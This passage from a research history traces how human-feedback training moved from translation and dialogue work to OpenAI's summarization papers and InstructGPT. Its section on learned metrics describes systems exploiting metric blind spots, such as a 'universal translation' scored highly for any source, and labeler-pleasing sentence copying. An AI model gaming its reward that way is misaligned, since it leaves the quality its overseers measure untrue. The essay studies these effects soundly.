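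As expected, higher temperatures moved more of the reference words out of the lowest ranks in the system already trained on the talks, and so did the baseline. This shows that a word can move from its initial rank, contrary to what Choshen and colleagues had feared. However, a word that climbs from a very low rank to a middling one still won't appear in the translation, so this is weaker evidence than corrected errors would be.

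The baseline's effect differs from what Wu and colleagues had found. It added 1.9 points for the general system but only 0.2 for the one already trained on the talks. Wu and colleagues had trained and rewarded their models on the same data, which is closer to the second case.

### Which criticisms survive

Kiegeland and Kreutzer refute the general claim that rewards don't matter in translation. The eBay simulation had already suggested this, because correct BLEU rewards beat shuffled ones by two points on unseen product titles. But neither study repeats the Jerusalem experiment with the constant reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used different training data and a simpler reward, and even with their TED system a constant reward had no notable effect. It is still unclear why a constant reward raised BLEU by 0.4 points in the Jerusalem experiment.

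Several of the original criticisms still hold. Reinforcement learning adds little when the rewards concern data the model has already learned from, and it can't start from an untrained model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept both points and conclude that the method is useful where people can supply rewards but no references, and where a model trained on other data already exists. The Heidelberg group had been interested in that situation from the beginning.

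They also accept that minimum risk training uses biased estimates, but it performed best in both of their settings. Its advantage comes partly from receiving five scores for every sentence, while the policy gradient received one. A program can supply the extra scores automatically, but human raters would have to judge five times as many translations.

Part of the improvement again came from reducing the need for beam search. For the system already trained on the talks, the best policy gradient method gained 0.9 points with greedy decoding and 0.4 with a beam of five. The general system gained 4.7 points with greedy decoding and 4.5 with the beam, so it had learned something that beam search could not have found.

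The trained systems were also less affected by very wide beams. Widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered both starting systems' scores by about a quarter of a point, a well-known effect in which more search leads to worse translations. The best policy-gradient systems' scores barely fell. One explanation is that training on their own output had reduced exposure bias.

The 2021 study doesn't answer Google's question either. It measured success by BLEU, which was also the reward, and its simulated ratings had none of the noise of human ratings. It shows that training with a policy gradient can increase the reward when the reward is informative, but not that readers would prefer the resulting translations.

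### Rewards from learned metrics

A natural response to Google's doubts is to replace BLEU with a metric that agrees better with human judgments. BLEURT, for example, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings by comparing a text with a reference. It can recognize a correct translation that uses different words, which BLEU can't. Minimum risk training works with any such metric because it needs only a score for each sampled translation, not the formula behind it.

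The drawback of neural metrics is that they can have blind spots, and training may expose them. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses minimum risk training to analyze automatic metrics, and its title refers to one such blind spot. A universal translation is a text that the metric scores highly regardless of the source sentence. A system rewarded by such a metric could learn to produce that text for every source.

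BLEU is harder to fool in this way, because a fixed sentence can't share many words with thousands of different references. A learned score can be very unreliable. When Kreutzer trained a reward model on eBay's star ratings, shuffling the words of a translation barely lowered the predicted score. Metrics trained on large collections of careful ratings should be much better, but a high score from the metric that served as the reward is still weak evidence of quality. A system can raise its BLEURT score by translating better or by exploiting the metric's errors, and distinguishing the two requires a separate check, ideally by human readers.

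## The published record: what the assistant recipe shared with the earlier work

OpenAI developed the assistant recipe over three papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to follow many kinds of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

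All three papers cite earlier work on translation, dialogue and summarization. A citation shows that the researchers knew of a study, but not that they took anything from it. The researchers credit a specific idea to earlier work in only a few places, most clearly for the KL penalty.

### Who cited whom

Ziegler and colleagues cite the controlled rating study by Kreutzer and colleagues and the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues as examples of using human evaluations as rewards. They also mention the simulated rating errors of Nguyen and colleagues and the self-feeding chatbot of Hancock and colleagues, giving each of the four studies no more than a sentence. They say their own work differs mainly in combining learning from preferences with a large pre-trained language model.

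They say more about Böhm and colleagues' paper on reward models for summarization, which appeared in the same month and which they call concurrent work. They credit it with a closer study of one news dataset, and describe their own project as broader and larger because it covered more tasks, used more data, collected new judgments as the model improved, and used a large language model both to write the text and to predict the reward.

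The groups knew some of the same research. The reference list of Böhm and colleagues includes two Heidelberg papers on learning from scores, one of them the controlled rating study. That study and the MIT chatbot paper both cite 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who used human preferences to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Kreutzer and colleagues say that their method differs because it learns from an offline log, and that none of the earlier work had systematically studied how reliable the feedback was. Christiano is also an author of all three OpenAI papers.

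In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues named Böhm's and Ziegler's papers as the most closely related work and said they followed both. They said their project differed from Ziegler's in using larger models, collecting feedback in batches, supervising labelers more closely, and using separate networks to write text and to predict its reward during training. They traced the pairwise reward model to research on learning to rank, in which search engines learn from people's judgments or clicks how to order results.

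Their list of earlier work on human feedback in translation names the eBay study by Kreutzer and colleagues and, mistakenly, the actor-critic paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, which used BLEU as its reward and had no human feedback. The same paragraph later lists the actor-critic paper correctly, among studies that trained on automatic scores. The list omits the Heidelberg rating study, although that study's reward model makes it the closer precedent in translation.

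The Heidelberg study had also found that scores made better training data than comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues instead cite a 2019 paper by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems to support their choice of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues, who did cite the Heidelberg study, chose comparisons after first trying ratings from 1 to 10. Even good labelers used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model's outputs changed. They also note that if many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The Heidelberg researchers had standardized their scores, and they used a fixed set of 800 translations, so an improving model could not cause drift.

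The strongest statement of influence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who write that the recent work on summarization was "in turn influenced by" studies of human feedback in dialogue, translation and four other areas. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the list repeats the six areas from the 2020 paper in the same order and again includes the actor-critic paper. The 2020 paper said only that researchers had also used human feedback in these areas, and neither paper explains what any of the studies contributed. The two papers share several authors, who may have reused the list. When they describe their method, Ouyang and colleagues say that they follow Ziegler and Stiennon.

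### The source of the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues say they follow two papers by Natasha Jaques and her coauthors for the KL penalty, the 2019 chatbot study and *Sequence Tutor* (2016), which OpenAI cites by its 2017 conference date. Stiennon and colleagues credit only the chatbot study. Ouyang and colleagues give no source for the penalty, though they say their reinforcement learning follows Stiennon and colleagues.

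*Sequence Tutor* contains the objective that the MIT group later used for its chatbots, but its rewards came from rules of music theory rather than human feedback. The paper traces the idea to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a given policy, and cites work from 2007 and 2012. The penalty for moving away from that policy therefore reached OpenAI from control theory through work on music and dialogue.

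Ziegler and colleagues kept the objective but changed the training algorithm. The MIT group had used Q-learning, whereas OpenAI subtracted the penalty from the reward and trained with PPO. In some experiments, OpenAI also adjusted the strength of the penalty, β, automatically to keep the model at a chosen distance from its starting point. After each batch, the program computed

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e), where e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

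If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 12, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. If the model is too close to its starting point, β falls.

In the story experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive the text was. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward and no penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", much as MIT's chatbots trained without a penalty had produced garbled questions.

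The penalty's reference model also changed. Ziegler's main summarization experiments used the pre-trained language model, which had never been trained on reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used a model already fine-tuned on summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used one fine-tuned on labelers' demonstrations. In the later work, the penalty therefore preserved what the model had learned from demonstrations as well as its general ability to write.

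### Five systems compared

The table compares InstructGPT with four of the earlier systems.

| System | Starting model | Who gave feedback | Form and amount | Collection | Training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay translation (2018) | Encoder-decoder trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs | Shoppers | 148,000 star ratings; 164,065 clicked titles with search queries | Offline, from logs | Several offline methods, including a reward model and minimum risk training | BLEU, error rate, query recall |
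| Heidelberg ratings (2018) | General-purpose German-English translation system | Bilingual students | Scores for 800 translations from 16 students; comparisons of 400 pairs from 14 | Offline | Reward model, then policy gradient | Automatic scores based on references |
| Darmstadt summaries (2019) | Two summarizers; reward model built on BERT | Crowd workers in an earlier study | Three-point ratings of 2,500 summaries | Offline | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Human ratings on 30 and 20 articles; ROUGE |
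| MIT chatbots (2019) | Dialogue models trained on film dialogue or Reddit | Website visitors | 14,232 exchanges, with rewards computed from the text; some votes | Offline | Q-learning with a KL penalty | Ratings from 90 crowd workers |
| InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters | About 40 screened contractors | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts; rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for about 33,000 | In batches, some from improved models | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO with a KL penalty | Preferences on new customers' prompts; ratings; public tests |

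Each of the four earlier systems had one task. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and a single reward model scored answers to all of them. Among the prompts used for comparisons, 45.6 percent asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4 percent were open questions and 11.2 percent asked for ideas. Chat made up 8.4 percent and summarization 4.2 percent. Translation had no category of its own and appears in the paper's examples as a kind of rewriting. About 96 percent of the data was in English.

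InstructGPT also differs in the source of its supervised training data. Nearly all the earlier systems learned from existing human-written text, such as parliamentary translations or film dialogue, before any reinforcement learning. No comparable collection of good answers to customers' requests was available, so Ouyang and colleagues paid labelers to write them.

Both translation studies measured success with automatic scores, while the other three projects had people judge the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues warned that judgments from the same people who supplied the training labels show only that the model has learned to please them. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. This group also clearly preferred InstructGPT to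 GPT-3.

### Choosing and supervising the labelers

eBay and MIT collected feedback from whoever happened to use their systems. OpenAI hired people to judge outputs, but at first with poor results. In 2019 labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers just checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

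Stiennon and colleagues responded by training all their labelers, answering questions in a shared chat room and regularly comparing the labelers' choices with their own. This took thousands of labeler hours and a lot of the researchers' time. Ouyang and colleagues kept these practices and added a screening test, which measured, among other things, how closely candidates agreed with the researchers about which outputs were best and which texts were sensitive.

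The Heidelberg group remained skeptical. In 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues had promoted pairwise preferences in three papers, but that nobody had evaluated how reliable such judgments were. This is too strong, because Ziegler's and Stiennon's papers both report how often people agreed. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since two people picking at random would agree 25 percent of the time on the best of four summaries and 50 percent of the time on the better of two. A simple correction is

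(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Project and pair of judges | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler, two labelers, Reddit summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler, two researchers, Reddit summaries | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon, labeler and researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang, two training labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |

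(The main text of the 2019 paper gives the 46 percent as agreement between researchers and labelers, but its appendix puts that figure at 38 percent.)

Ziegler's labelers agreed about as little as the Heidelberg students, whose alpha for comparisons was 0.24, while agreement was clearly higher in the later projects. These agreement levels are only roughly comparable, because the tasks differed and the students could also state no preference. However, OpenAI had not tested rating formats against each other as carefully as Kreutzer and colleagues had.

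Screening may not explain the improvement. Ouyang's second group of labelers, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the screened group. Most InstructGPT comparisons came from a single labeler, for cost reasons. In this respect the data is closer to eBay's, where most titles had one rating, than to Heidelberg's, where researchers averaged scores from up to sixteen people.

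### Several outputs per prompt

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to choose the best of four outputs, because a labeler who has read a long prompt can judge several answers to it with little extra reading. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula from two outputs to four, so that the probability of choosing an output is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare two outputs at a time.

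Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced several hundred thousand comparisons, but these were not independent, since each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of a general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together, which also saved computing time because the model had to process each output only once.

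Böhm and colleagues had formed pairs in the same way in 2019, but from separate ratings instead of rankings.

### New judgments as the model improves

The four earlier systems in the table learned from judgments of outputs that existed before training. As a model improves, its outputs may differ from those the reward model learned to score. In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept sending new outputs to labelers during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times.

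For summarization, labelers preferred the model trained with online data collection to an offline version on 64 percent of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71 percent) and 65 percent of news articles. The evidence is limited because results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. For cheerful and descriptive stories, where 5,000 comparisons were enough, online collection made almost no difference.

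Online collection was also hard to manage. An error in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time quality checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting feedback in batches instead, and noted that Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about dialogue in 2016. This is one of the few places where an OpenAI paper links a practical decision to the earlier dialogue research.

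Stiennon and colleagues worked in batches, alternating between collecting comparisons and retraining their models. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, but most of their comparisons involved outputs from models that had received only supervised training. Repeated collection was therefore a smaller part of InstructGPT than the usual diagram of the recipe suggests.

### Which parts existed before 2020

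Researchers had already used most parts of the recipe separately:

- Supervised training before reinforcement learning was standard in translation from 2015.
- The Heidelberg group trained reward models on human scores and comparisons in 2018 and used them to improve a translation system.
- Gao and colleagues learned rewards for summaries from real users' comparisons in 2019.
- *Sequence Tutor* used a KL penalty in 2016, and the MIT group combined it with human reactions in 2019.
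- Böhm and colleagues built their reward model on a pre-trained language model in 2019, although they kept that model fixed.

Ziegler and colleagues combined all of these elements in 2019. Their main summarizers had no supervised training on summaries, but the team also tested a version trained first on the reference summaries and then by reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty. If the reference summaries count as demonstrations, this was already the complete assistant recipe, applied to one task at a time.

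The full recipe did worse than the version without demonstrations. Labelers preferred the simpler version's summaries for 80 percent of Reddit posts and 74 percent of news articles. The researchers also found 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 11 of 30 for the full recipe. The simpler version did better on accuracy because it copied sentences from the source, and copied sentences are usually true. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless started with supervised training a year later. Labelers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model to the human-written summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large.

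InstructGPT also added a component resembling an earlier translation method. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including French-English translation. Raising β lowered the reward without fully restoring the lost abilities, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in ordinary training on GPT-3's original training text. This reduced the declines, though translation remained worse than in GPT-3. The eBay study, following Google's translation researchers, had also added maximum likelihood training to a reward-based objective, but did so to stabilize learning. Ouyang and colleagues cite no source for their version, and the similarity alone doesn't show that they took it from translation.

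None of the four earlier systems obtained instructions the way OpenAI did. Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions, because it was trained to continue text, so labelers had to write the first prompts as well as the answers. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on these examples and offered it to customers at the start of 2021. Customers then sent it instructions, which OpenAI used to train the next models. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the final set of demonstrations, but customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model.

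## Why the earlier work did not become the standard: the explanations tested

By the end of 2019, researchers outside OpenAI had used human judgments to improve translation, summarization and semantic parsing, and had separately tried most parts of the method later used to train assistants. Yet in 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that hardly anyone had studied how best to improve a system with feedback from real people. At least six explanations are plausible, and the table shows what evidence we would expect if each were the main cause.

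| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| User signals were too noisy | Careful ratings succeed where casual ones fail, and methods based on them spread |
| Base models were too weak and narrow | The same feedback achieves more with a better starting model |
| Translation had better supervision | Ratings add little where good references exist |
| Label budgets were too small | Small sets of labels fail |
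| Reinforcement learning was unstable | Older algorithms fail and newer ones succeed |
| No organization had a general-purpose product that needed the method | Adoption follows the arrival of such a product |

Most of the evidence is about whether learning from feedback works under given conditions. Much less of it is about why people adopted or ignored the method, and people may not use a method even if it works.

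### Noisy signals from users

eBay's star ratings are the best case for this explanation, since shuffling them made no difference to the trained system. In their reliability study, Kreutzer and colleagues then gained about one BLEU point from 800 carefully rated translations, after 148,000 casual ratings had achieved nothing. This contrast suggests that reliability matters more than quantity, although the two experiments also differed in their texts, languages and reward models.

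In their 2020 paper on real products, Kreutzer and colleagues discuss difficulties with user logs besides noise, including deterministic logging and training objectives that reinforce poor outputs, along with the remedies described earlier. They warn that updating a live system directly from feedback is risky because some of it is malicious or unrepresentative, and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016. Because asking users to rate several outputs would interrupt their tasks, the researchers suggest less intrusive signals, such as whether a user copies a translation unchanged. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much bias a reward model introduces or how much noise it removes. Companies mostly used their logs to find serious errors and to decide whether to keep or replace a system, which Kreutzer and colleagues call a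 lost opportunity.

These obstacles explain why companies didn't learn from their logs, but they don't apply to paid raters, who were available throughout the period. Paid raters were also inconsistent, but so were OpenAI's. The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. If one output in each pair is better and every labeler independently picks it with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72.6 percent agreement implies a p of about 0.84. On these assumptions, the method worked even though roughly one choice in six was wrong.

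Noise therefore convincingly explains why eBay's star ratings failed, but it is a poor explanation for why the earlier work in general didn't become the standard. Böhm and colleagues at Darmstadt trained a useful summarization reward on crowd workers' ratings, and their method didn't become standard either.

### Weak and narrow base models

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) tested how much the starting model matters. They trained small pre-trained models of 117 or 220 million parameters on seven language tasks. For each task, they compared supervised training, reinforcement learning alone, and reinforcement learning after supervised training. Most of the rewards were automatic scores.

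Reinforcement learning alone worked well when the model could already do something like the task. GPT-2 could continue a film review before any further training, and rewarding positive continuations made them more positive than supervised training did. Reinforcement learning alone worked badly on two unfamiliar tasks, writing a sentence from a given set of words and describing selected cells of a table. On both, the models learned to repeat parts of the input. The KL penalty contributed to this by holding the new model close to a starting model that couldn't do the task. Training the model on reference outputs first, and measuring the penalty from the resulting model, largely fixed the problem.

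Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning scored higher on automatic metrics than supervised training alone in six of the seven tasks. Human raters judged outputs from five of the tasks and confirmed an advantage in three.

The Darmstadt study provides unusually direct evidence that pre-training improves the reward model. With the same human ratings, a reward model built on BERT predicted people's judgments much better than one without a pre-trained language model.

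InstructGPT's results separate the effect of a model's size from that of its breadth. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters at successive stages of training. At a given size, labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. Putting examples of good answers in its prompt helped, training on demonstrations helped more, and reinforcement learning helped further. At 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred the final model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with examples in 71 percent. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter final model to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

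The method therefore didn't depend on enormous models. Ramamurthy and colleagues also found that their 220-million-parameter model outperformed supervised models with three billion or more parameters on the table-description task. Neither result shows that the method would have worked as well with a narrow model, such as a 2018 translation system, which could only translate. Even the smallest InstructGPT model had learned from a broad range of internet text.

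A better starting model doesn't always gain more from feedback. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, rewards improved the system already trained on TED talks by about half a point, and the general-purpose system by several. Feedback seems most useful when a model can produce good outputs sometimes but not reliably. Pre-trained language models were at that stage on many tasks at once.

Dialogue groups around 2020 also relied more on larger pre-trained models and rating-based filtering than on reinforcement learning. Google, for example, trained LaMDA to produce the replies that crowd workers had rated highly and to predict the workers' ratings of quality and safety, as Fernandes and colleagues describe.

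Of the six explanations, narrow base models have the best experimental support, but no experiment has trained both an old translation system and a pre-trained language model on the same human ratings.

### Better supervision for translation

Translators had produced millions of reference sentences long before anyone thought of rating machine output. In the Heidelberg study, human ratings added 1.1 BLEU points where references could have added up to seven. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that references helped more than rewards, even though their rewards were simulated and had none of the noise of human ratings. When they trained their general-purpose system on its own translations of the talks without rewards, BLEU didn't improve, so the rewards did contain useful information.

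Back-translation was another alternative and required no human work. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, untranslated text added about three times as many BLEU points as reinforcement learning. None of these studies compared back-translation directly with human ratings, but a team with limited time had good reason to try it first.

Ratings should have been most attractive where references were missing. But Kreutzer and colleagues remark that starting from a trained model, as is usually advised, requires the supervision that reinforcement learning was supposed to replace.

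Later results for translation fit this explanation too. InstructGPT translated worse than the original GPT-3. On English-German translation, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did no better than supervised training. Combining the two improved automatic scores, but no human evaluators judged the translations.

Better supervision from plentiful reference translations is probably the main reason human ratings didn't take hold in translation, but it doesn't explain what happened in summarization or dialogue. Summarization also had plentiful references, yet models trained on human judgments produced summaries that people preferred, first at Darmstadt and then at OpenAI. Many of the reference summaries were not very good, which left more room for improvement than professional translations do.

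### Small label budgets

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert writes that open research groups doubted the method long after ChatGPT appeared, partly because they couldn't afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data. Few university groups could have spent that much in 2018 either. The semantic parser improved more with a bigger simulated log, which suggests that more data would have helped, although that log also contained no human errors.

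But several studies succeeded on very little. The Darmstadt group paid for no new training labels, because its reward came from ratings that other researchers had published. Ramamurthy and colleagues improved a system with even fewer judgments, in an experiment with the task of writing a sentence from given words:

1. Three crowd workers compared two sentences for each of 417 pairs. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.28.
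2. A pre-trained model with 11 billion parameters learned to predict the majority's choice. Given a preferred and a rejected sentence, it scored the preferred one higher about 70 percent of the time.
3. Reinforcement learning then used these predictions as its reward.

In a new round of comparisons, people preferred the resulting sentences in 682 cases and those of a system trained on an automatic score in 587. That is only 54 percent, but the difference was statistically significant. The large pre-trained reward model probably made up for some of the missing data, which again supports base models as an explanation.

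The same researchers tested whether a fixed budget should go to labels or to demonstrations. For the film reviews, a classifier trained on sentiment labels supplied the reward. When they trained it on a tenth of the labels, the score for positive continuations fell only from 0.602 to 0.598. Supervised training on positive reviews reached 0.539, and training with the reward still scored higher when supervised training had five times as much data. But sentiment is easy for a classifier to recognize, so the saving in data may be smaller for a quality like factual accuracy.

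Large budgets did not guarantee success either. The Montreal team collected nearly 200,000 crowd scores for its Alexa chatbot, but the selector trained on those scores alone did no better than a fixed rule.

What the earlier groups could not have paid for was the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report the computing needed for each stage in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second:

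| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Not counting the labelers' pay, learning from feedback was a small extra expense for a company that already had GPT-3. Everyone else first had to cover the larger cost of training such a model. A small label budget is therefore a weak explanation for disappointing results on single tasks. It better explains why no university built a general assistant, which needs demonstrations and comparisons for many kinds of request.

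### Unstable reinforcement learning

Researchers in the late 2010s had good reason to regard policy gradients as troublesome. Training could collapse into nonsense, and Choshen and colleagues had reported that a constant reward worked as well as an informative one. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that dropout often made training diverge, and that translation systems which chose words by one procedure in training and another in testing earned high rewards in training but did badly in tests. They also report that removing the KL penalty raised the sentiment score for film reviews from 0.602 to 0.838 but made the text much less natural.

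They also blame the lack of shared software and benchmarks for the impression that reinforcement learning was impractical for language, and they published a software library to change this. Without such tools, each group had to work out the same details for itself.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that instability was not the main obstacle. If it had been, PPO, the more elaborate algorithm that OpenAI used, should have been the solution, but the paper found that PPO wasn't needed. The researchers trained language models on two sets of human preferences, one for dialogue and one for summaries. A plain policy gradient beat PPO in every setting, by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. Julia Kreutzer, who had worked on the Heidelberg translation studies, was a co-author.

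They then examined PPO's additions separately. Clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities, took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and removing it did no harm. Another addition is a setting for how much the algorithm relies on a critic's predictions instead of the actual final reward. Greater reliance on the critic makes the updates less noisy but can bias them. The models earned the highest rewards when the algorithm used the full final reward and kept the critic only as a baseline.

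The best method in their tests, REINFORCE leave-one-out, needs no critic. It samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with a baseline, the average reward of the others. If four answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the first has a baseline of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.4, while the last has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of −0.27. The earlier groups' reward models could have scored the extra answers.

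Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the older reports of instability came largely from training that began with random or weak models. They reason that samples from a strong pre-trained model vary less, as Wu and colleagues had suggested in 2018, so the updates are less erratic. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because all their experiments started from strong models.

A 2022 result from Ramamurthy and colleagues appears to conflict with the 2024 study by Ahmadian and colleagues, which treats a whole answer as a single action, as the Heidelberg group had done. When Ramamurthy and colleagues used an equivalent setting for film reviews, sentiment improved but the text became less natural. Their model had 117 million parameters, while the 2024 study included models with seven billion. The simpler method may work with a stronger model, but the tasks and rewards also differed.

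Even at OpenAI, reinforcement learning was not always part of the procedure. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the company trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on only the model outputs that received the highest possible rating. Translation and dialogue researchers had already tried this filtering approach. In 2023 other researchers introduced direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, open groups adopted it within a year, once they found that it needed a lower learning rate.

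Researchers quickly adopted a simpler method, which suggests that complexity had discouraged them before. Instability and missing tools therefore probably slowed the spread of reinforcement learning, but they can't explain why the earlier groups' simpler methods, such as training on highly rated outputs, didn't spread either.

### No general-purpose product

Most of the customer requests that OpenAI used for training asked for open-ended writing or ideas, for which there is no single correct answer.

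Ouyang and colleagues tested whether existing datasets could have met this need. They trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models handled customers' requests about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than a model trained on demonstrations for only 13,000 prompts. The public collections favored tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification. A company whose product was translation or search had no comparable reason to pay for demonstrations of every kind of writing.

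Lambert's textbook dates the wide interest in learning from human feedback to the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data.

However, the order of events counts against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI had already developed the method on stories and summaries in 2019 and 2020, when it had no assistant to sell. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's use with language models to a 2018 research proposal on using learned rewards to align AI systems with people's wishes. OpenAI's researchers thus had a non-commercial reason to continue, which eBay's translation team presumably lacked.

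Having a product did not guarantee adoption either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had widely used language products before 2020. According to Lambert's textbook, many companies doubted that they needed reinforcement learning after ChatGPT's release, and people commonly said that instruction tuning (supervised training on demonstrations) was enough. Lambert thinks the companies that adopted the method early did better, but this is an insider's judgment, not a controlled comparison.

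The Darmstadt summarizers are the most useful case for telling the explanations apart. They had usable ratings, almost no labeling costs and training that worked. They also beat systems that used references more directly, but they had no broad base model and no product that required one.

That pattern favors base models and products over the other four explanations, but it comes from only one case. The study's small human evaluation may not have convinced other researchers. The paper also appeared the same month as OpenAI's first paper on the subject, so its approach had little time to spread before larger models replaced it. A general-purpose product is a strong explanation for the assistant recipe's form and fame, but a weaker one for why the earlier methods stayed within their fields.

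### What the retrospective accounts credit

Most histories of the method start with other research. The historical chapter of Lambert's textbook begins with TAMER, a system that learned a reward model from people's scores of an agent's actions. It continues with work on Atari games and reaches language models with Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, mentioning none of the earlier studies of translation or dialogue. Lambert says the chapter deliberately concentrates on work that led to ChatGPT and isn't a full survey. The omission shows how little the earlier work figures in the usual account of the method's origins, but it doesn't explain why.

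Lambert and colleagues attribute the step from summarization to general question answering mainly to larger starting models and larger sets of human data, and don't try to separate the two causes. Lambert joined the field after ChatGPT, when he built a team to work on the method, so he has first-hand knowledge of the later period but not of the decisions that eBay or the Heidelberg group made in 2018.

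Kreutzer took part in the earlier work, and her explanations changed over time. In 2018 she and her colleagues blamed unreliable ratings and expected larger applications to succeed. In 2020 they added the constraints of commercial systems. In a 2024 paper with Ahmadian and others, she emphasized the strength of the starting model. Each explanation fits the experiments the researchers had just done. None of these papers was written to explain why the method failed to spread.

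### Causes that changed together

InstructGPT was far larger than the models in the Heidelberg experiments of 2018 and had learned from much broader text. OpenAI also screened its labelers, collected more judgments, used a different algorithm and worked on requests from paying customers. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could explain why the earlier work did not become the standard.

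Separating the effects of the six factors would take a large experiment. Even with only two settings per factor, such as an old and a new base model or casual and careful raters, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and each would need several training runs and a human evaluation. Researchers have tested only small parts of this. Ouyang and colleagues varied model size and training stage, but only with GPT-3 models. Ahmadian and colleagues varied the algorithm, but only with strong models. Kiegeland and Kreutzer varied the starting system, but with simulated rewards.

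The factors also depend on one another. A weak model produces few good samples, which makes reinforcement learning less stable and increases the number of ratings it needs. A broad model makes a general product possible, and the product provides user requests and the money to pay labelers. It therefore makes little sense to assign each factor a fixed share of the result, since the value of better ratings, for example, depends on the model that learns from them.

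Even testing all 64 combinations would show only which conditions make the method work. Its adoption also depended on what researchers had read, what their employers wanted and which product happened to succeed, and no one can rerun that history with one of these factors changed.
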